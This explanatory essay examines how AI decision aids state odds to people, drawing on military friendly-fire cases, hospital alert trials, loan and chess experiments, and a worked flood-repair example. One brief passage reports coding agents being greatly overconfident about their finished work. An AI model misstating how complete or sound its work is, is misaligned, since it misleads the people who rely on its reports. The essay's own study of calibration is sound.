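In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraqi border and killed both of its crew. The case is a standard example of trusting a machine too much. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot system had classified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Tornado's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

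This fits automation bias, but the crew had little basis for contradicting the machine. A stated confidence might not have helped, because even a very accurate classifier can give mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriot batteries engaged nine hostile missiles. Suppose the system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile and recognised every real missile. It would raise about four false alarms and nine true ones, so about 31% of its alarms would be false. A crew who knew only that the system was 99.99% accurate on friendly aircraft would be far too confident in its alarms.

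The usual example of the opposite mistake is from 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, reported that it was descending and linked it to a military code. The inquiry pointed to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack.

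Kahn and colleagues go further than the official findings when they write that the crew rejected a correct identification by the Aegis system. Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude and received its code correctly, but it could not determine the type of aircraft. The crew had to work that out from the data, so they had no "civilian" identification to overrule. The case is better evidence that people under stress can misread correct information than that they refuse a machine's advice. It also suggests that adding one more correct number to a crowded screen may not be enough to prevent such mistakes.

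### Scores for sepsis and sudden decline

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and delay in treating it can be fatal. Many hospitals use software that continually estimates each patient's risk of sepsis or sudden decline and alerts staff when that risk exceeds a threshold. The software doesn't estimate the chance that a treatment will work.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a widely used model from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model's discrimination was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, and its calibration was also poor.

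| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. That burden is acceptable if finding a case early prevents more than about eight times the harm that an unnecessary examination causes. The missed cases are harder to defend, particularly if staff assume that a patient without an alert is safe.

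Epic has since revised the model, but the timing of its predictions was also a problem. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the Epic model's discrimination was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the model did about as well as chance. Much of its apparent performance came from signs that doctors were already acting on. A doctor who treats the score as independent confirmation makes the same mistake as the radiologists who overlooked the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own.

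Scores for general decline perform better, though the more complex ones don't always outperform the simpler ones. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six of them on 362,926 hospital stays. The best, a machine-learning model called eCART, had a discrimination of 0.895. NEWS2, a points system that a nurse can add up by hand, reached 0.831, higher than the 0.808 of Epic's AI-based index.

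### Whether the alerts save lives

An accurate alert helps only if someone acts on it in time. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California organised this response. The system raised an alert when a patient's risk of serious decline within 12 hours reached about 8%. The alerts went to specially trained nurses in a remote centre, who reviewed each case and called the ward when necessary.

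Among patients who reached the threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days where the system was in use, compared with 20.4% where it wasn't. After adjustment for patient differences, the risk of death was 16% lower. The hospitals adopted the system at different times but not at random, so other improvements may explain part of the difference. Many of LeClerc's road-salting students treated a 20% chance of frost as a "no", and the hospitals' design deals well with this problem. The hospitals had decided in advance that an 8% risk was enough to act on, so nobody on the ward had to interpret a small-sounding number in a hurry.

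Randomised trials have since given stronger evidence. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a system that looks for signs of nurses' concern, such as extra checks on a patient at night. The trial randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with 60,893 stays, to use the system or continue as usual. The risk of death was about 36% lower with the system. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, which may mean that staff noticed trouble sooner. The system showed risk as green, yellow or red, so the trial did not test whether doctors and nurses would have done better or worse with a percentage.

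An alert may be useful without AI. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) randomised the order in which 45 wards in Saudi Arabia switched on an alert based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower with the alert. Because the rule is so simple, much of the benefit probably comes from prompting staff to look at a patient again. None of the three studies compared the same alert with and without a stated probability, so they can't show what stating one would add.

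### Deliberately bad advice to doctors

The alert trials measured the overall effect of systems that mostly worked. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when an AI is wrong. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge from written cases whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's sudden breathing failure. Some saw predictions from a normal AI model, while others saw predictions from a deliberately biased one that, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

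| | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Normal AI | 75.9% |
| Normal AI with image explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with image explanations | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy about four times as much as the normal one raised it. If these figures held in practice, the AI would have to be sound for about 80% of patients just to leave overall accuracy unchanged, close to the 83% that the icing aid needed. The explanations highlighted the parts of an X-ray that had influenced the model, which sometimes had nothing to do with the disease. This should have alerted clinicians to the bias, but adding explanations to the biased model improved accuracy by 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. Two thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be biased in this way. The cases had no strict time limit and no real patient depended on the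 answers, so the effects on a busy ward may be larger or smaller.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing advice about actions. The study asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Seeing an AI's recommended dose influenced what the doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation did not increase this influence. How useful doctors said they found the explanations did not predict how much the advice changed their prescriptions. The AI did not give the patient's chance of surviving on the recommended dose, so the study did not test the effect of stated odds of success.

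The wording of an AI's advice can matter more than whether the advice is biased. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) had 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians read summaries of calls to a mental-health crisis line and decide whether to send medical help or the police. Without AI, neither group treated callers differently by race or religion. When a biased AI recommended the police more often for Black or Muslim men, both groups followed its bias. When the same AI only flagged a risk of violence and left participants to choose the action, their decisions stayed unbiased.

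This agrees with the results from pilots in simulated icing, where wrong information did more harm when given as a command than when it described where the ice was. A flood system could likewise report a probable channel through the embankment without telling the controller to open the gate. The controller would then have to think of an action and estimate its chance of success without help, which would take longer than using a ranked list of options.

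## Better ways to state the odds

A flood system that only describes the danger leaves the controller to estimate the odds, but a controller who sees "0.71" may misread it or give it the wrong weight. Designers can also keep the estimate and change what the screen shows, for example by removing most of the number's detail.

### Above or below 50%

*Coarsening* means replacing a continuous score with a few categories, such as above or below a threshold. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested it on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. They read simplified versions of real loan applications and decided which to approve. After ten practice cases, each specialist judged 50 more, ten in each of five conditions. In one condition they saw no AI advice, in another they saw the AI's exact estimate of the chance that the applicant would repay on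 time, and in the other three they saw only whether that estimate was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. They earned ten cents for each correct decision and had no time limit.

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| Exact probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

Specialists decided correctly 4 percentage points more often when they saw only whether the score was above or below 50% than when they saw the exact probability, and 6 points more often than with no AI. They also took 43 seconds per application instead of 46. The exact probability's advantage over no AI could be due to chance.

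The 4-point gain has a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 7.3 points, and it shrinks to 2.9 points after adjusting for differences in how hard the applications were. The specialists could have gained much more by always following the AI, which would have been right 82% of the time, compared with 66% for approving everyone.

At the end, the 149 specialists chose which kind of help they wanted: 69 chose the exact probability, 45 a threshold signal and 35 no AI. Many also preferred a threshold above 50%, although the 50% signal had worked best.

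### Why less information can help

In this experiment the AI had all the specialists' information, so their judgement could not improve its estimate. They still gave their judgement a lot of weight, a mistake that the threshold signal partly corrected.

Suppose a specialist thinks an applicant has a 40% chance of repaying, and averages this with the AI's estimate. If the AI's estimate is 55%, the average is 47.5%, and the specialist wrongly refuses the loan. If it is 90%, the average is 65%, and the specialist approves. If these two estimates are equally common, applicants in the "above 50%" category repay 72.5% of the time. A specialist who sees only the category averages 40% with 72.5%, gets about 56%, and approves both applicants.

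Showing only whether a score is above a threshold can also do harm. A specialist whose own estimate is 20% would approve the applicant with the 90% score, because the average of the two numbers is 55%. If shown only "above 50%", the same specialist would arrive at 46% and refuse. In the experiment, specialists mostly followed the threshold signal when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and often overruled it otherwise. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the exact number is always at least as good as the threshold signal for people who combine evidence correctly.

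The threshold comes from the costs of the two possible mistakes. If a repaid loan earns b and an unpaid one loses c, approving a loan with a chance p of repayment earns, on average,

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is zero when p = c / (b + c), the break-even probability for a lender who knows only the AI's estimate. The experiment paid the same for both kinds of correct decision, so the break-even probability was 0.5. If an unpaid loan cost four times what a repaid one earned, it would be 0.8.

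The best threshold for a human reader could differ from the break-even probability, because moving the threshold changes people's behaviour as well as the advice. A higher threshold makes "above" more convincing and "below" less so. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the break-even probability is still close to the best choice if a small shift in the threshold hardly changes who follows the signal, and if the cases in which people follow it resemble the rest. A poor choice of threshold removed the benefit, as the results for 30% and 70% show.

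A recommendation may not help everywhere. In LeClerc's road-salting experiment, the percentage helped students but a recommendation made no measurable difference. The threshold there was 17%, so the computer often recommended salting on nights that would probably stay above freezing. The threshold for loans was 50%, which fits the common habit of reading anything above one half as "yes", and this may be part of the reason the recommendation worked there. The threshold for the flood repair is about 80%, and no one knows which of the two experiments it would resemble.

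### When people know something the AI does not

A second experiment found no benefit from coarsening the probabilities. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid people recruited online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could look things up, but the AI, GPT-4o, had no internet access. They were right 68.9% of the time without AI, 72.3% when they saw its exact probability, and 72.5% when they instead saw the average for one of three probability bands (24%, 57% or 81%).

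The researchers explain this with a curve, V(x), the share of correct decisions when people see a calibrated probability x. If the curve bends upwards, people do at least as well on average when they see the exact probabilities as when they see only the average of them, so coarsening cannot help. If the curve is straight within a band, coarsening does no harm either. The measured curve bent upwards overall and was close to three straight pieces, one for each band.

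These participants had something to add to the AI's estimates. When the AI put the chance at 50%, they were right 62% of the time, and they reported using outside sources for almost two thirds of the statements. The loan specialists had no such advantage in the experiment, but specialists making real loans may. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2025), which studied a company that lends to small businesses, found that loan officers added more to profits, beyond the AI's recommendations, when decisions drew on more "soft" information, which is hard to reduce to numbers.

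A flood controller often has this kind of information. Suppose a crew reports unusually firm ground, which doubles the odds that a repair will hold. A stated chance of 0.78 then rises to 0.88, above the break-even probability of 0.806, while a stated chance of 0.30 rises only to 0.46. If the screen had shown only "below 0.8" in both cases, the controller couldn't tell which repair was now worth attempting.

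Changing costs cause a similar problem. If the relief gate jams and darkness raises the cost of evacuation from 20 to 35, the repair needs only a 0.65 chance of success to be worth trying, and a controller who sees "below 0.8" can't tell whether the chance is that high. The loan experiment kept the costs fixed, and its designers have planned further work on private information. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025) registers a follow-up with 200 to 300 specialists that adjusts the threshold to each person's past decisions. Their model predicts a gain of 2.5 points from this adjustment, but the registration lists no results.

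Neither format made people as accurate as the AI alone, which was right 82% of the time on loans and 73.3% on the statements. The fact-checking team got its best result, 74.9%, by letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leaving the rest to people. They estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, people would add almost nothing on this task. Where the AI is that good and a person need not decide, who decides matters more than how the odds are displayed. This doesn't apply to a flood service that has little evidence about its AI's accuracy.

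### Frequencies, ranges and sets

A *frequency* such as "71 of 100 similar repairs held" shows what the percentage refers to. LeClerc's students did slightly better when the chance of frost was given as days in 100 than as a percentage. Near the threshold, they salted 11 percentage points more often with the frequency, both when salting was worthwhile and when it wasn't. The frequency seems to have made them more cautious without making them better at telling which days needed salt.

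A frequency also implies that someone counted real cases. If a language model generated 0.71 as text, without counting any repairs, "71 of 100 repairs" would describe records that don't exist.

A *range* shows how much evidence supports an estimate. It makes no difference to a controller who must act immediately and wants the lowest average loss, because a repair with a best estimate of 0.71 has the same expected loss however uncertain that estimate is. The range is useful when there is time for a check. If it runs from 0.36 to 0.92, more information could change the decision, because the break-even probability of 0.806 falls inside it. If it runs from 0.68 to 0.74, the whole range is below break-even, and more evidence of the same kind almost certainly wouldn't change the decision.

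*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which showing information about an AI's uncertainty improved decisions compared with showing only its prediction. That supports showing uncertainty in some form, but doesn't establish that a range is better than a single probability.

*Conformal prediction* produces a set of plausible answers, with a guarantee about how often such sets contain the right one. Suppose the flood service has 19 old photographs of wet patches whose causes are now known. It records the probability that the AI gave to the true cause in each photograph and ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest. If the sets should contain the true cause at least 90% of the time, the service uses the eighteenth probability as the cutoff, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that probability is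 0.15, the system lists every cause rated at least 0.15. For a new photograph rated 0.92 for seepage and 0.08 for a channel through the bank, it lists only seepage. If the ratings were 0.70 and 0.30, it would list both.

Sets made this way contain the true cause at least 90% of the time on average, even if the AI's probabilities are badly calibrated. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine past cases, though with so few the sets may be too large to be useful. The guarantee no longer holds if the new cases differ from the old ones, as they might in an exceptional flood. Even when it holds, the rate may be below 90% for a particular kind of embankment.

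Conformal sets are of little use for predicting the outcome of an action. If a repair has a 0.71 chance of holding, a set with 90% coverage has to include both "holds" and "fails", which the controller already knew were the possible results. The sets are better suited to the diagnosis. A set with two causes could prompt the controller to look for the second one, much as the changing confidence display helped pilots reconsider which kind of ice they had.

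### Track records and explanations

A track record, such as "24 of the last 40 repairs rated near 0.7 held", shows readers whether past estimates were accurate. The city-photo experiment showed that it is harder for readers to use such a record to improve the estimate for today's repair, so the system should make the correction itself and use the record to show that someone has checked the result. Because of the optimizer's curse, the record should cover the options that the system ranked first.

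An overall record also can't replace an estimate for the case at hand. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots benefited from seeing the icing aid's current confidence even though they already knew its overall reliability.

Written explanations are popular, but they can lead people to rely more on an AI without making them more accurate. Marusich and colleagues had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but none of the explanations measurably changed their accuracy.

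An exploratory analysis suggests why. Without explanations, people followed correct predictions noticeably more often than wrong ones. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions as much as on correct ones, and in some conditions more. The extremely persuasive explanations also led to the slowest decisions, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared.

These results seem to conflict with the law-school experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which short explanations greatly improved accuracy. The difference is probably whether readers can check the explanation. They can follow an argument about a logic question and find the faulty step, but they can't check a claim that a student's few absences suggest a pass. In a flood, "the repair will probably hold because conditions are favourable" is useless because the controller can't check it. "The repair assumes that the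 lower road is open" is worth including because the controller can radio the crew and ask.

### Judging first and waiting

Some remedies change the order of work rather than the stated odds, such as having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In the timed version of Swaroop and colleagues' alien-medicine task, this reduced over-reliance but added 14 seconds per patient. But in the loan experiment, Dreyfuss and Hoong randomly varied whether specialists saw the application or the AI's signal first, and whether they gave an estimate in between, and neither change had a systematic effect on their decisions.

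The two results are compatible, because judging first helps people who copy the AI too readily, whereas the loan specialists were too reluctant to follow it. A flood service would need to know which mistake its controllers make before using 14 of their 120 seconds on this step. In a quicker version, the controller would press one key for a preferred action before the list appears. The recorded choices would also let the service work out later how often the list changed people's minds, and whether the change was for the better.

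An even simpler method is a forced delay, in which the screen withholds the advice, or the button that accepts it, for a few seconds to give people time to think. Marusich and colleagues cite a comparison of several ways to improve how people rely on language models. Some of these reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions.

The earlier figures for checking advice assumed that the advice is wrong 30% of the time, that following wrong advice loses 20 units, and that each minute of delay loses 2 units. With these figures, a 30-second delay loses 1 unit, so it is worthwhile only if it leads the controller to catch more than one in six of the wrong recommendations.

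Extra time doesn't reliably produce better thinking. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) used a chess engine to judge more than 80,000 moves from almost 1,600 games between professional players, and found that faster moves tended to be better. This may be because players think longest when they can't find a good move, not because hurrying helps, and the same study linked greater time pressure to worse moves. The result also fits Klein's account of experts who recognise a workable action quickly. Such experts gain little from a delay, and novices may also gain little if they have nothing to think about.

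### Attention without a recommendation

A system can also point out that a decision matters without recommending anything. The most direct comparison is the chess experiment mentioned earlier, in which Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, play full games. In some games, an *action signal* revealed the best move at critical moments. In others, an *attention signal* marked the same moments but gave no move. The players had no AI help in the remaining games.

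Both signals were better than no help. Attention signals made players slow down at the critical moment. Action signals sped up that decision, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on later moves without the AI, losing some of the time they had saved.

One possible reason is that advice from a strong chess program assumes excellent follow-up moves, which people may fail to find, as Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. The same assumption can inflate a stated chance of success. If the relief gate's 0.64 depends on a crew closing it at exactly the right moment, the chance is lower for a tired crew that has never done this. A system should estimate what will happen when the people available carry out the plan.

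The attention signal gave expert players more than 70% of the action signal's benefit, but it helped novices less, and they often needed the move itself. Poulidis and colleagues expect action signals to be better when speed is critical or people are exhausted, provided the advice is reliable. An experienced controller with ten minutes might do well with "Check the foot of the bank before choosing", but an inexperienced one with two minutes left probably needs the options.

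The chess AI was almost always right about the best move, but a flood system won't be. An attention signal also fails if the system misses the critical moment, because the controller may take silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

### Asking a chatbot for options and odds

A controller could also ask a general-purpose language model, and developers have published rules on how their models should express uncertainty. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, advised expressing uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does. It ranked a confident right answer best and a confident wrong answer worst, below a hedged wrong answer or no answer. Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models, the constitution published in January 2026, says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence.

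The ranking suits questions that have a definite answer. It helps less with an embankment repair, because "it will hold" can't be a confident right answer when the true chance is 0.71. The advice about affecting the user's behaviour is more useful here, since uncertainty about the repair matters most when the chance of success could be either above or below the break-even probability.

In the calibration tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra was fairly well calibrated on public events, but coding agents were greatly overconfident about finished work. These tests measure only how accurate the stated odds are. A model could do well on them and still give a guess about an embankment without labeling it as one.

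A good reply would begin by saying what counts as success and by when. If there is no time to ask the controller, the model should state its assumption, such as "holds for six hours". It should then say whether each chance comes from records, a simulation or its own judgement. For its own judgement, "roughly 60 to 80%, my own estimate" is more honest than 0.71. Writing only "likely" would be worse, since readers disagree widely about what that word means. The reply should also give the chance that the bank survives if nobody acts, and ask about the consequences of failure if the controller hasn't supplied them.

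A model might also be less overconfident if it lists the ways a repair could fail before it estimates the chance of success. In the coding study, reviewing agents that first looked for bugs were less likely to share the same wrong prediction, though this result from software may not apply to embankments.

### The flood recommendation, rewritten

The original screen showed "Temporary repair: 0.71 chance of success". The version below is an untested proposal based on the arguments above.

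> The temporary repair is about 70% likely to hold for six hours.
> This estimate comes from 100 simulator runs and has not been checked against real repairs.
> If the repair fails, the district floods before people can leave.
> The repair needs about an 80% chance of holding to be better than the relief gate.

The first line rounds the number because the second decimal can't affect the choice. With 100 runs, chance variation alone gives a range of 0.62 to 0.80, which is entirely below the break-even probability of 0.806. The second line matters most when the stated chance is above that level. An unchecked 0.85 would appear to justify the repair, but simulators can overstate the chance of success by far more than 0.05.

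The "about 80%" in the last line changes little, even though it depends on the gate's uncertain chance of success. If that chance is as high as 0.75, the gate's expected loss is 15, and the repair needs a 0.85 chance to match it. If the gate is much less reliable than the system estimates, the controller can evacuate instead at a loss of 20, so the repair still needs a 0.80 chance.

Four lines for every option may be too much for a person in a hurry. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, the lines above take about 11 seconds, and three such options take more than half a minute, over a quarter of the time available. People may also fail to use what they read. Hardly any of LeClerc's students said they had compared the costs of their two choices, even though they had no emergency to deal with. The crew of the Vincennes misread correct information that was in front of them.

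This objection is right about the screen but not about the information. Most of the four lines don't need to appear during the emergency. The service can decide beforehand what counts as success, test the simulator against past repairs, and teach controllers what a failed repair leads to. It can also agree the costs in advance, as flood managers already do when they set thresholds for action. The system can then do the remaining arithmetic, and the controller needs only one line:

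> Temporary repair: about 70%. Needs 80%.

This takes two or three seconds to read. Like the threshold signal in the loan experiment, it shows whether the repair's chance of success is high enough, but it also includes the number, which a controller may need after hearing something from the crew. People may still treat "needs 80%" as an order, and a ten-second decision may not leave time to read even this.

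The second number must also change with the situation. A controller who has learned from experience that repairs need an 80% chance of success could reject a good one on a night when the gate is jammed and evacuation would cost 35. The line should then read "about 70%, needs 65%", because the repair is now the better of the two remaining options, though it was the worst of the original three.
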